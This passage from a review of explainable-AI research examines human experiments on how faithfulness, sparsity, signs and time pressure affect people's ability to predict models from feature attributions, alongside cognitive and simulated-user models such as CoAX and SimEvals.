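Deletion tests of faithfulness depend on what replaces the deleted features. They also partly reward compactness, because they give the best scores when a few features carry most of the evidence. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of methods for explaining image models, describes a good map as one that focuses on a few distinct areas and makes the model's score drop quickly when those areas are deleted. Nguyen's measure of lost confidence stops after ten words, so it gives a list truncated to ten words the same score as the full list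 and can't detect what truncation loses. A correlation between scores on such tests and people's accuracy could therefore reflect faithfulness, sparsity or both.

People can often guess an image model's output without help. On the leaves, people without maps were right 75 percent of the time, so even perfect predictions would have given a usefulness score of only 1.33. That is just below what Grad-CAM achieved on the wolves, where the maximum was 1.62. The smaller effects on the leaves therefore don't show that the maps were less informative.

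### Why the findings conflict

The strongest evidence for faithfulness is that accuracy fell steadily as Nguyen replaced good words with random ones. Colin and colleagues' control maps also support it, since they scored below all six real methods on both datasets where maps helped. The evidence for simplicity is that the 40 key words helped people in the editing task and that simpler maps did better on the wolf images. People who used anchors were also faster, but this evidence is more doubtful.

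Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how widely faithfulness varied within each study. Nguyen compared good explanations with random ones, whereas Colin and colleagues correlated scores across six methods that all reflected the model to some degree. Without the random highlights and the weaker version of LIME, Nguyen's results would show no consistent relationship either.

The type of input also matters, because readers can usually tell which way a highlighted word like "hilarious" pushes the output, but not which way a highlighted patch of fur does. Nguyen's participants could also see the highlights while guessing, whereas Arora and colleagues and Colin and colleagues removed the explanations first, so their participants had to find a rule that applied to new cases. Simple rules are easier to reuse, which would favor simple explanations even if more detailed ones described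 each case better.

A faithfulness score no better than random is a good reason to reject an attribution method. Small differences in score between two reasonable methods are a poor guide to which one will help people more.

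## Experiments under time pressure

Existing attribution methods differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows which property helped people. Nofshin and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own explanations, each with chosen properties. They then asked people to predict a model's output, with or without time pressure. Their experiment is probably the most direct test so far of whether time pressure changes how useful faithfulness and sparsity are.

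The researchers call their approach XAIsim2real, after "sim-to-real", a robotics term for practicing in simulation before using real machines. A simple program, the proxy user, stands in for a person and tries many combinations of model, task and explanation. The researchers then recruit people only for combinations in which the proxy does much better with one explanation than with another. This saves money, but the human studies then cover only cases chosen for their large predicted effects. In the first version of the paper, they reported that most of the combinations they tried showed no advantage for any property.

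### Four kinds of explanation

Besides faithfulness and sparsity, the researchers varied robustness, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They measured its opposite:

instability = the largest value of ‖w(x) − w(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for x′ within a fixed distance of x

Here w(x) is the list of weights for input x, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. If two similar applicants differ by 0.1 and their weights differ by 2, the ratio is 20. An explanation that gives every applicant the same weights has an instability of 0.

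For some models, an explanation can be both robust and faithful. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the same weights are right for every input. If a model's output rises and falls like a wave, faithful weights have to change from one input to the next.

The study compared four types of explanation: faithful, sparse, robust, and both sparse and robust. Each was meant to be as faithful as its other properties allowed. These are their average scores on the three-input model described earlier:

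| Explanation | Non-zero weights | Cases where it implies the wrong decision | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3.9 | 7% | 46 |
| Sparse | 2 | 4% | 60 |
| Robust | 4 | 34% | 0 |
| Sparse and robust | 2 | 40% | 0 |

The researchers padded the "faithful" explanations with unnecessary weights, which made them slightly less faithful than the sparse ones, so "dense" is a more accurate name for them on this model. The robust explanations were wrong in at least a third of cases because they used the same weights for every case, while the model switched between two inputs.

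### The proxy user

The proxy is a decision tree that makes at most two checks in a row, such as whether a total is above zero. It learns which checks to make from ten examples with the correct answers. For each case, it receives the input, the explanation and a weighted sum of the two, with numbers rounded to one significant figure to resemble mental arithmetic.

One version of the proxy gets the sum of all the terms, and the other uses only the two terms with the largest weights. The researchers assume that people under time pressure also use only those two terms, but someone in a hurry might guess or look at a single number.

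The first version of the paper gives the proxy's simulation accuracy for both the three-input model and the model that weighs ten features differently in different regions:

| Model | Terms added | Dense | Sparse | Robust | Sparse and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three inputs | All | 92% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Three inputs | Top two | 69% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Ten inputs | All | 99% | 51% | 54% | 54% |
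| Ten inputs | Top two | 51% | 51% | 54% | 54% |

On the three-input model, the proxy did about equally well with dense and sparse explanations when it added every term. When it added only two, its accuracy fell by 23 points with dense explanations and stayed the same with sparse ones. The researchers therefore predicted that people would do best with sparse explanations under time pressure, and equally well with both without time pressure.

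On the ten-input model, by contrast, a proxy that added every term was almost perfect with dense explanations and close to chance with sparse ones. When it added only two terms, no explanation helped much. Limiting the proxy's arithmetic therefore made sparse explanations best only for the model where two weights were enough.

The human studies of forward simulation used only the three-input model. This was practical, since few people would multiply and add ten pairs of numbers thirty times. But it left out the model on which sparsity meaningfully reduces faithfulness.

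### Diagnosing aliens

The researchers recruited 287 people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and kept the 156 who passed comprehension checks. The median group size was only 10. In the forward-simulation task, participants judged whether aliens were healthy or sick from measurements such as glow and antenna length. The researchers presented the explanation as advice from an "alien researcher" and left AI out of the instructions, so people's opinions about medicine or AI should have had little influence.

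Participants first spent as long as they liked studying ten aliens with the correct diagnoses, and wrote down their strategy. They then diagnosed 30 more aliens without feedback. The explanation stayed on screen throughout.

People in the timed condition saw one clock for the whole test and another with a suggested time for each alien, which they could exceed. A published screenshot shows 6:58 left overall and 13 seconds left for the current alien, which would fit a limit of seven minutes, or 14 seconds per alien. The researchers took this procedure from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024).

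The study put people under time pressure only during the test, so it measured how well they can apply, but not find, a strategy in a hurry.

The researchers chose the 30 test cases based on the proxy's earlier results rather than at random. In ten cases, the proxy had done equally well with every type of explanation. In another ten, it had been right with the explanation the researchers expected to work best, and in the last ten it had been wrong with that explanation. Someone who behaved exactly like the proxy would therefore get at most about two-thirds of the cases right with the "best" explanation. This makes the test stricter, since people could easily have contradicted the simulation, but their scores don't measure how accurate they would be on ordinary cases.

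### Why the dense list was hard to shorten

The screenshot of the alien shows the participants' task. The dense weights below are the published ones, and the sparse weights are the same list without the padding.

| Measurement | Value | Dense weight | Product | Sparse weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core temperature | 90 | −0.13 | −11.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Glow | 40 | −1 | −40 | −1 | −40 |
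| Antenna length | 20 | +0.6 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing score | 100 | +0.5 | +50 | +0.5 | +50 |
| Total | | | +10.3 | | +10 |

A total above zero means the alien is healthy, so both lists give the right answer. The padding on core temperature and antenna length requires two more multiplications but barely changes the total.

A hurried reader who uses only the two largest dense weights would get −40 + 12 = −28 and diagnose a healthy alien as sick. The padding weight of 0.6 is slightly larger than the useful 0.5 on the hearing score, so the reader uses the padding weight instead. If the padding had been 0.4, the same reader would have used the two weights that matter and got the right answer. The proxy's difficulty with dense explanations therefore depends partly on an arbitrary number the researchers chose.

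The sparse list also makes a shortcut easier to find. The list's only negative weight is on glow, and the alien is sick if its glow is above 50. Someone who notices this can check one number instead of doing the arithmetic. If people did better with sparse explanations, the reason may be that these revealed the model's rule, not that two products are easier to add than four. An explanation of a lender's model that used two of its many features would also reduce the arithmetic, but it wouldn't usually reveal a rule this simple.

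### The strategies people wrote down

The researchers grouped participants' descriptions of their strategies across all the tasks, including two that involved other kinds of question:

| Strategy | People |
|---|---|
| Multiply each measurement by its weight, add up and check the total | 15 |
| Check whether a measurement with a negative weight is above 50 | 4 |
| Check whether a forbidden measurement has a weight of zero | 9 |
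| Compare the direction of a change with the sign of its weight | 8 |
| Misuse the explanation | 8 |
| Ignore the explanation or call it unhelpful | 44 |
| No strategy | 16 |

These categories account for 104 of the 156 people. Only 36 of those 104 described a strategy that the researchers considered reasonable for their task. At most 19 described one that works for forward simulation, even though that was the task in two of the four studies.

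Many of those who ignored the explanation tried to work out the model's rule from the examples. Sixteen invented logical rules about combinations of measurements, 11 came up with healthy ranges, and nine looked only at the highest or lowest measurements. Among those who misused the explanation, four expected the measurements to match the weights.

Participants found a reasonable strategy more often when they had the type of explanation the simulation favored for their task. They also tended to fall into two groups, those who had learned to use the explanation during training and those who hadn't, much like Baer and colleagues' participants with fully correct highlights.

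Participants also rated the explanations after the test. They generally recognized the intended properties, but they gave the dense explanations high scores on a question meant to measure sparsity, which asked whether the information narrowed down what they had to look at. The researchers suspect that participants read this as a question about usefulness.

### The effect of the clock

The researchers' table shows no significant differences between explanation types among all participants under time pressure. However, they write that people did worse with dense explanations than with sparse ones (p < 0.01), apparently referring to the top half of participants, whom they analyzed separately. Dense explanations were no better than the two robust types, even though the robust ones implied the wrong diagnosis in at least a third of cases.

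Without time pressure, the top half of participants did better with both dense and sparse explanations than with robust ones, as predicted. Participants as a whole didn't follow this pattern, which the researchers think is because the amount of mental arithmetic made their answers noisier. Across all the tasks, 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation predicted were significant among all participants, and 13 among the top half.

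The lack of a significant result among all participants is weak evidence that sparsity didn't matter. With ten people per group, a difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations for a standard test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That would be about 16 to 31 percentage points if scores varied as much as in the study by Baer and colleagues, where standard deviations ranged from about 12 to 24 points. The proxy's gap between sparse and dense explanations was 19 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

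The result among the top half has a different problem, because the researchers chose those people by their test scores, which were also the outcome. Dropping the lowest scores makes the rest vary less than the whole group's scores did, so standard significance tests give false positives too often. By a rough calculation for scores that follow a bell curve, comparing the top five of ten people in each group, which is about the size of the groups here, would give false positives about 11 percent of the time instead of 5.

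It is reasonable to ask, as this analysis does, whether an explanation helps people who have learned to use it. Those people could have been identified from the strategies they wrote down before the test, without using their scores. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the type of explanation affected who found a good strategy.

To show that time pressure makes sparsity more valuable, researchers also need to test whether the gap between sparse and dense explanations is larger under time pressure. Finding a significant difference under time pressure and none without it isn't enough. Testing whether the gap changes takes many more people than testing the gap in either condition alone. The May 2024 version of the paper, which Nofshin and colleagues revised that September, had only eight people per explanation type. It reported the same general pattern, with sparse explanations best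 under time pressure and dense ones about as good without it, but some margins of error overlapped.

Like the apartment experiments, this study does not test the trade-off between faithfulness and sparsity, because the sparse explanations were at least as faithful as the dense ones. Even a much larger version could not show how much faithfulness is worth giving up for sparsity, though it could show how much sparsity helps when faithfulness does not drop.

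The two main models are extreme cases, since two weights are almost always enough to predict the output of one and little better than guessing for the other. Choosing an explanation is harder in intermediate cases, such as when a short list of weights is right 80 or 85 percent of the time. The proxy's 69 percent accuracy with dense explanations can't serve as a break-even point because it depends on the size of the padding.

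### Tasks that favored other explanations

The other two tasks show that the best property depends on what people need to find out. In one, a version of the compliance officer's problem, participants had to say whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement. The ten-input model made the diagnoses. As predicted, faithful explanations worked best, because sparse ones often omitted the small weight that would have revealed the violation.

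In the counterfactual task, participants predicted whether a risk score would rise or fall after a measurement changed. The score followed a steady trend with steep ripples on top. The faithful weights described the slope of the nearest ripple, which is a poor guide to the effect of a large change, while the robust weights described the trend. Among all participants, robust explanations significantly outperformed only sparse ones, but the results for the top half matched all the researchers' predictions. Some people with robust explanations succeeded by ignoring them. The researchers suggest that weights that never changed were easier to ignore, so people could study the measurements instead.

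### Does time pressure explain the earlier disagreement?

Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies of forward simulation seem to disagree. Nguyen found that people predicted a model's output better with more faithful explanations, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted it better with fewer features. On this view, people benefit from faithfulness when they have time to use all the information and from sparsity when they are rushed.

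The earlier studies offer little support for this because neither varied time pressure. They also don't clearly contradict each other, since Nguyen's clearest result came from putting wrong words into lists of a fixed length, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared exact formulas of different lengths. Wrong information and extra arithmetic could both hurt, with or without time pressure.

The claim is more plausible if it covers limited effort, not just limited time. The researchers used time pressure to limit how much mental effort people spend, but people can run out of effort without a time limit. Someone paid a fixed amount for an online task may not want to do eight multiplications for every apartment, but can take in ten highlighted words at a glance. The two studies may have reached different results because their explanations took different amounts of work per item. In the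 reader-error model, time pressure and harder arithmetic both increase the error that each extra number adds.

In the simulation with the ten-input model, the proxy that added only two terms did no better with a sparse explanation than with a dense one. Time pressure may therefore make a full explanation useless without making a short one useful. In that case, a designer might do better to give people more time or show them the total than to choose between sparse and dense explanations.

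### Time limits on people taking advice

More research has studied time pressure in AI-assisted decisions, where people see an AI's answer before giving their own. As in the earlier experiments on joint decisions, the scores measure whether people are right, not whether they can predict the AI. If an AI wrongly calls a genuine hotel review fake, answering "fake" is a mistake in a decision task but correct in forward simulation. The visible answer also matters more under time pressure, because someone in a hurry can copy it without using the explanation.

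Swaroop and colleagues had people choose medicines for aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom as its reason. Its recommendation was the best choice 60 percent of the time, acceptable but inferior 20 percent of the time, and wrong the remaining 20 percent. People earned one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70 points.

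In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the clock alternately shown and hidden. Once people had experienced the clock, they kept working quickly even when it was gone. This made it difficult to compare timed and untimed blocks, so in the second experiment each of the 316 participants worked entirely with or entirely without a clock. The suggested time was 60 seconds per alien. "Bad advice copied" is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people gave as their own answer:

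| AI's recommendation | Clock | Average score | Seconds per alien | Bad advice copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Shown first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's recommendation first, time pressure almost halved the time they took and barely changed their score, but they copied bad advice significantly more often (p = 0.008). Relying on the AI seems to have kept their average score up while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

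Some people relied on the AI much more than others, and those who copied more bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who copied more scored about 0.55 when they saw the recommendation first and 0.70 when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half did well even when they saw the recommendation first, so requiring people to answer first under time pressure may help some of them and only slow others down.

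Swaroop and colleagues connect copying to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. Research they review suggests that people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner, much like the hurried loan officer who stops at the +4 for income. If people read attributions that way, the order of the weights could matter as much as their number, but neither this study nor the one by Nofshin and colleagues tested the effect of order.

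In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people normally get right only about 55 percent of the time. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. One group got no explanation, one saw words highlighted by the feature-attribution method LIME, and one read a justification written by ChatGPT. The AI was right on half of the reviews.

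Each person judged some reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, some with an added penalty of 80 cents per mistake, and some with a 30-second limit for earning the bonus. The researchers measured how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Under the time limit, both rates fell with LIME, and both fell significantly with ChatGPT's justifications. Haduong and Smith conclude that people rushed and relied more on the AI, and one participant described doing this. But greater reliance should have made people accept more good advice, and they accepted less. Perhaps they also had too little time to reconsider their first answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which giving people less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI.

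An analysis that combined the explanation groups found a clear decline only in how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Accuracy fell slightly.

The experiment doesn't show whether a more faithful or a sparser explanation would have helped. The researchers didn't vary the number of words that LIME highlighted. ChatGPT wrote its justifications without any information about how the classifier worked, and could have justified either answer for the same review.

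Haduong and Smith found that people took an average of 30 seconds per review with no time limit, but only 20 seconds under a 30-second limit. On average, they hurried even though they had enough time to work at their normal pace. A visible clock may affect people by making them anxious as well as by reducing their time. If so, simulating time pressure only by having a proxy user do less arithmetic leaves out part of the effect.

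## What people do with an attribution, from think-aloud studies and cognitive models

One of Nofshin and colleagues' simulated readers handled a long list by adding up only the two largest terms. Real readers may do something else, and how much faithfulness and sparsity matter depends on what they do. If they add up the weights, each extra weight takes effort and each wrong one distorts the total, but neither property matters if they ignore the weights.

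Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud as they predicted an AI's answers, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five attributes, such as alcohol content and acidity. Each student used two of these three displays, for ten cases each:

- No explanation, just the five values.
- Unsigned bars, which showed how important each attribute was but not which answer it favored.
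- Signed bars, with blue bars pushing toward one answer and red bars toward the other.

The bars had no numbers on them, because the researchers wanted to avoid overloading people. Readers could therefore compare lengths instead of doing arithmetic.

The unsigned display also set negative scores to zero, so it showed only the attributes that supported the AI's answer. For the loan applicant, it would show bars for income, years in job, savings and account age, but none for debt or missed payments.

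### Adding, matching and ignoring

With signed bars, all the students compared the total amount of red and blue. One chose an answer because alcohol had "a very large red bar", and another noticed there was more blue. The students often looked only at the largest bars, but considered the small ones when red and blue were nearly equal.

This self-truncation is flexible. A reader of the loan table who sees that +4, −3 and −2 nearly cancel can go on to the three small contributions that reverse the decision. If income had contributed +9, the reader could safely have stopped after three. A designer who cuts every list to three weights removes the small ones even when readers need them.

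With unsigned bars, students used several strategies. Some still added up the bars, but had to work out from earlier cases which answer each attribute supported. One of them thought that high sulphates favored one answer but that the other bars outweighed them. This student doesn't seem to have realized that, by the published definition, all the visible bars supported the same answer, so knowing the direction of one would have been enough.

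Others picked out the attributes with the longest bars and tried to remember a case with similar values. One student recalled an earlier wine that was also high in alcohol and sulphates, and gave the same answer.

A few participants looked for patterns in the bars alone. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint is more important than Alcohol", whatever the wine's values were. This is unreliable because the same bar can mean different things. For example, income might be the most important feature for both a rich applicant and a poor one.

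Some students stopped using the explanation, as many of Nofshin and colleagues' participants did. Like people given no explanation, they then chose a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest. One student had used the bars a lot at first but stopped because the resulting predictions were sometimes wrong.

People can also assume that the AI will give the same answer they would. The CoAX study discouraged this by calling the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2", but the assumption seems common when people know the subject. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people predicted an image classifier's correct answers more accurately, and its mistakes less accurately, when they were familiar with the objects. Saliency maps weakened this tendency, so an explanation may help partly by reminding people that the AI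 doesn't process images the way they do.

### Reading the chart or learning the model

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online, after excluding 165 who failed a comprehension check. Each person saw one kind of display for one dataset. They practiced on 20 cases with feedback and then made 72 test predictions. People with an explanation could see it for half of these. The table shows how often they predicted the AI's answer, where guessing would give about 50 percent:

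| Display | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars, visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned bars, visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars, hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned bars, hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanation | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

People predicted the model's output most accurately when they could see signed bars, but those bars nearly reveal the answer. On the forest data, hiding the bars cut accuracy from 95 to 57 percent, no better than that of the group that never saw an explanation. These people had learned to read the chart but apparently not to predict the model's output without it.

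On the other two datasets, people may have remembered something useful. The paper reports that, in general, people who had seen either kind of bar did significantly better than the group without explanations when the bars were hidden. But in its tables, only one of the six comparisons is significant, for unsigned bars on wine. The groups without explanations were also small, with about 16 people per dataset if random assignment went as planned.

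Faithfulness may explain why signed bars worked best on the forest data. Those bars came from SHAP, and the others came from LIME, whose contributions don't necessarily add up to the model's output. But the models and datasets also differed, so the study can't separate these causes.

### Which strategies worked

The researchers couldn't ask 335 people to explain every prediction, so they inferred each person's strategy from the pattern of answers. For each block of 18 test predictions, they chose the strategy that fitted best. These are the shares when people could see unsigned bars:

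| Strategy | Share across the three datasets |
|---|---|
| Add up the bars, supplying the directions from memory | 37–39% |
| Use a few attributes and ignore the bars | 22–35% |
| Match remembered cases on the attributes with the longest bars | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the bars alone | 3–7% |

Another 14 percent of participants fitted random guessing best, and the researchers left them out of this analysis. While the signed bars were visible, all the remaining participants fitted the adding strategy. After the bars were gone, only 32 to 65 percent kept adding from memory, and the rest went back to using a few attributes.

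Among people who could see unsigned bars, those who added were the most accurate on all three datasets, and significantly more accurate than those who ignored the bars. Those who matched remembered cases came second on the income and forest data, but on the wine data they were not significantly more accurate than those who ignored the bars.

However, the researchers inferred the strategies from the same answers they used to measure accuracy. Someone who gets most answers right will tend to match whichever strategy usually gives right answers, even if they used a different one. Randomly assigning people to be taught different strategies would better test which one works.

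### A simulated memory

CoAX itself is a program that imitates these strategies. It predicts a new case by recalling similar old ones. Each remembered case counts more if it is similar and recent:

influence = e^(−α × distance) / √t

The distance is how much the two cases differ on the attributes the reader is attending to. t is the time since the reader saw the old case, and α sets how quickly influence falls with distance. Cases that have faded too far have no influence.

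Suppose α is 10 and a reader remembers two loan applicants. The reader saw the first, whom the bank approved, four steps ago. That applicant is at a distance of 0.1 and has an influence of 0.37 / 2, or about 0.18. The reader saw the second, whom the bank refused, one step ago. That applicant is at a distance of 0.2 and has an influence of 0.14. The simulated reader predicts approval with a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), which is about 58 percent when calculated from the unrounded values.

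For the adding strategy, the program turns the total into a probability, which is close to 50 percent when the total is near zero. At one setting, the loan table's total of +1.1 would give a 75 percent chance of predicting approval, and a total of +4 would give 98 percent. If the bars have no signs, the program first guesses each bar's sign by retrieving cases with similar values from memory.

The researchers adjusted these settings to match each person's answers, including how many attributes the person used, from one to four. That number averaged 3.75 for people who added and 2.25 for people who matched cases on the longest bars. The first average may be unreliable, because its published standard deviation (1.07) is larger than is possible for values between one and four with that average.

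In simulations with the fitted settings, more forgetting lowered accuracy, but the number of features used had no consistent effect. This suggests that attending to fewer features doesn't necessarily make people's predictions better or worse. The effect may depend on which features they choose.

CoAX matched people's individual answers more closely than three general-purpose machine-learning programs did. But on a measure that penalizes extra settings, a small neural network scored better than CoAX for signed bars (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

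### From one attribute to nine

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to simulate an experiment that would be expensive to run, varying the number of attributes from one to nine with 100 simulated people per condition. Without an explanation, accuracy fell as the number of attributes rose. Unsigned bars reduced this loss, and accuracy went up with signed bars.

If people behaved like this, it would count against the view that fewer features are always easier. The researchers call the result only a hypothesis because they haven't tested it on people. It also follows largely from how the program works. When the simulated reader adds signed bars, an extra bar can add information but never causes a misreading. This is like setting e to zero in the reader-error model, which makes the full list always best.

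Without an explanation, the simulated reader has to work out from a handful of examples which attributes matter. With nine candidates, it is more likely to pick one that seems important only by chance. This may explain the fall in accuracy, though the researchers suggest that information overload might be the cause.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the AI used more attributes as the display grew. If it always used nine, the shorter displays left some out, and accuracy with signed bars would naturally rise as the display included more of them. If it used only the attributes on display, every explanation covered everything the AI used, as in the apartment experiments.

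Still, the simulation distinguishes extra facts about a case, which give people more to sort through, from extra weights, which can help them see which facts matter. An experiment could test whether long lists are a problem when people can read each item at a glance, by showing them three, six or nine signed bars for the same model.

### Weights and decision rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared a weighted sum with a small decision tree, each approximating an AI that judged wine quality or whether a mushroom was edible. The weights were rates that stayed the same for every case.

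In think-aloud sessions with 24 undergraduates, some roughly multiplied each attribute's value by its weight and ignored small products. Others looked only at whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the attribute's value was high or low. With a decision tree, people followed the branches, comparing one value at a time with a cut-off.

To change the AI's answer, some people shown weights calculated how much they had to change one attribute, while others estimated it. People shown decision trees moved a value past a cut-off, usually one at the top or bottom of the tree. With either explanation, some people just repeated a change they had made before.

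The researchers then tested 340 people online, each of whom saw weights, a tree or a mixture of the two. In forward simulation, neither format was always better:

- On mushrooms, people predicted the AI correctly 78.7 percent of the time with the tree in view and 65.6 percent with the weights.
- On wine, with the explanation hidden, people who had seen weights scored 72.3 percent and people who had seen the tree scored 63.9 percent.
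- Hiding the tree reduced accuracy by 11 to 15 points. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, perhaps because people had already learned the general pattern.

The researchers chose cases so that each explanation agreed with the AI 90 percent of the time. Someone who followed the mushroom weights perfectly would therefore have scored 90 percent. In this study, people lost about 24 more points because they had difficulty using the weights, which is more than the 10 points lost to imperfect faithfulness.

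Although the tree agreed with the AI on most of the original wines, it was a worse guide than the weights to changing the AI's answer. In counterfactual simulation, people changed the answer 43.6 percent of the time with weights and only 26.8 percent with the tree. The researchers' simulations suggest that this was because the tree and the AI switched answers at different points. Moving a wine past one of the tree's cut-offs changed the tree's answer 61 percent of the time but the AI's only 33 percent.

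The study also varied the length of the explanation, showing people either three or six non-zero weights, or a smaller or larger tree. Length made no significant difference. This is one of the few tests in which people predicted a fixed model's output from explanations of different lengths. However, it kept faithfulness equal, so it couldn't measure how much a less faithful short list would hurt people's predictions. There were only about 28 people for each combination of dataset, explanation and length, and the paper doesn't report how large a difference the data could rule out. The tutorial also advised people to focus on attributes that usually made large contributions, which taught them to shorten the long list themselves.

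The program that imitates these readers, CoXAM, treats effort as a price:

value of a strategy = chance of a correct answer − γ × seconds taken

Here γ is the penalty for each second spent. In CoXAM, reading a number takes one second and doing a calculation takes two, so reading a value and a weight and multiplying them takes four seconds. If this raises the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 84 percent, it is worthwhile only when γ is less than one percentage point per second.

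With a higher γ, the simulated readers used fewer attributes and made more mistakes, as Nofshin and colleagues expected of people under time pressure. But a formula that penalizes time will almost inevitably favor shortcuts, and none of the 340 people worked under time pressure.

### What removing the sign costs

In the CoAX study, people looking at unsigned bars scored 33 points lower on the forest data and 18 points lower on wine than people looking at signed bars. They also used a wider range of strategies, including some poor ones. Dropping the sign does make a display look simpler, and setting negative scores to zero makes it sparser by the usual count of non-zero weights, which would fall from six to four in the loan table.

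The gap was only 6 points on the income data and wasn't statistically significant. People may have filled in the missing signs there, since most know that extra years of education tend to go with higher pay, while few would know how a slope's angle affects an AI's prediction about the forest.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the sign, because the unsigned display also hid the opposing attributes. A fairer test would show every bar at full length and remove only the colors. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that image maps that discard negative evidence may be harder to interpret for the same reason. That could help explain why the 68 studies of such maps covered in *How explainable AI affects human performance* found no effect more often than a benefit. Neither paper tested this explanation.

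People may use the sign of a contribution poorly even when a chart shows it. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 546 people answered questions about charts of signed contributions to a house price. The published regression implies that a typical person using a bar chart in the first of two experiments would be correct about 87 percent of the time on which features mattered most, 44 percent on their direction and 49 percent on their combined effect. People did no better overall with waterfall plots, which place the bars end to end to show their sum.

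Two of the four direction questions asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased. SHAP contributions alone can't answer that, but 91 percent of participants thought they could. These participants also had no practice with feedback, whereas those in the CoAX study did and only had to judge which color won.

Verbal labels may make the sign of a contribution easier to use. *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools* (Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) tested labels such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility" on explanations of loan decisions and music recommendations. Without labels, people found explanations easier to understand when the contributions referred to the outcome they wanted, even if the AI's answer was negative. With labels, this framing no longer mattered. A label takes up more room than a bar, but it saves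 the reader from working out what a negative contribution to a refusal means. Participants rated how understandable the explanations were, so the study doesn't show whether labels also improve predictions.

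## Simulated users in place of people

Most human experiments have compared only a few explanations, often with too few people to detect moderate differences. Testing with simulated users costs less and avoids the effects of boredom. Nofshin and colleagues used a small decision tree to decide which explanations were worth showing to people, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues used CoAX to simulate results for displays they hadn't tried on anyone. Other researchers use simulated users to score the explanations themselves. These scores can show how much an explanation reveals about a model, but they leave out most of the effort people spend on an explanation, which is what makes short ones attractive.

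### Models trained to take the test

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a general method called SimEvals. Researchers first decide what a participant would see, such as a loan applicant's details and a list of weights, and what question the participant would answer. They then train a machine-learning model, as a proxy for the participant, on examples with the correct answers and test it on new cases. If the model is more accurate with one explanation than with another, the first probably contains more usable information about the answer.

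Chen and colleagues compared proxies with people on three tasks:

- Forward simulation on income records, for which they took the human results from Hase and Bansal.
- Predicting whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. The cases came from many different models, so memorizing one model's behavior wouldn't help.
- Detecting damaged training data, in which the researchers had replaced some high earners' ages with the average age.

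Each of the last two tasks had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, 20 per type of explanation. The "additive model" in the table is a model whose own feature scores serve as its explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Proxy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
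| Effect of an increase | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of an increase | Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of an increase | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Damaged data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Damaged data | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| Damaged data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Damaged data | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the proxies did much better with one explanation than another, people usually did too. The second task is the most convincing example. The signs of LIME's weights are almost enough to answer the question, whereas SHAP contributions alone are not. With LIME, the proxy reached 93 percent after only four training examples. Many people also learned to use LIME's weights, but others never did, so people's average was much lower.

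The agreement on forward simulation is weaker evidence. The proxies could see the explanation during the forward test, unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, so the perfect score with LIME may mean only that the weights revealed the output. The human results also didn't clearly separate LIME from Anchors, so the proxies had no firm ranking to match.

On the damaged data, the proxy's accuracy with SHAP rose from 63 percent with one explained record to 84 percent with ten and almost 100 percent with a hundred. The figures in the table are for a thousand. Nobody could read a thousand lists of weights, so the researchers showed people scatter plots. The proxy could use all the lists directly, and its score did not reflect the work involved. Chen and colleagues stress that their method measures only predictive information and that small differences between proxies may not hold for people.

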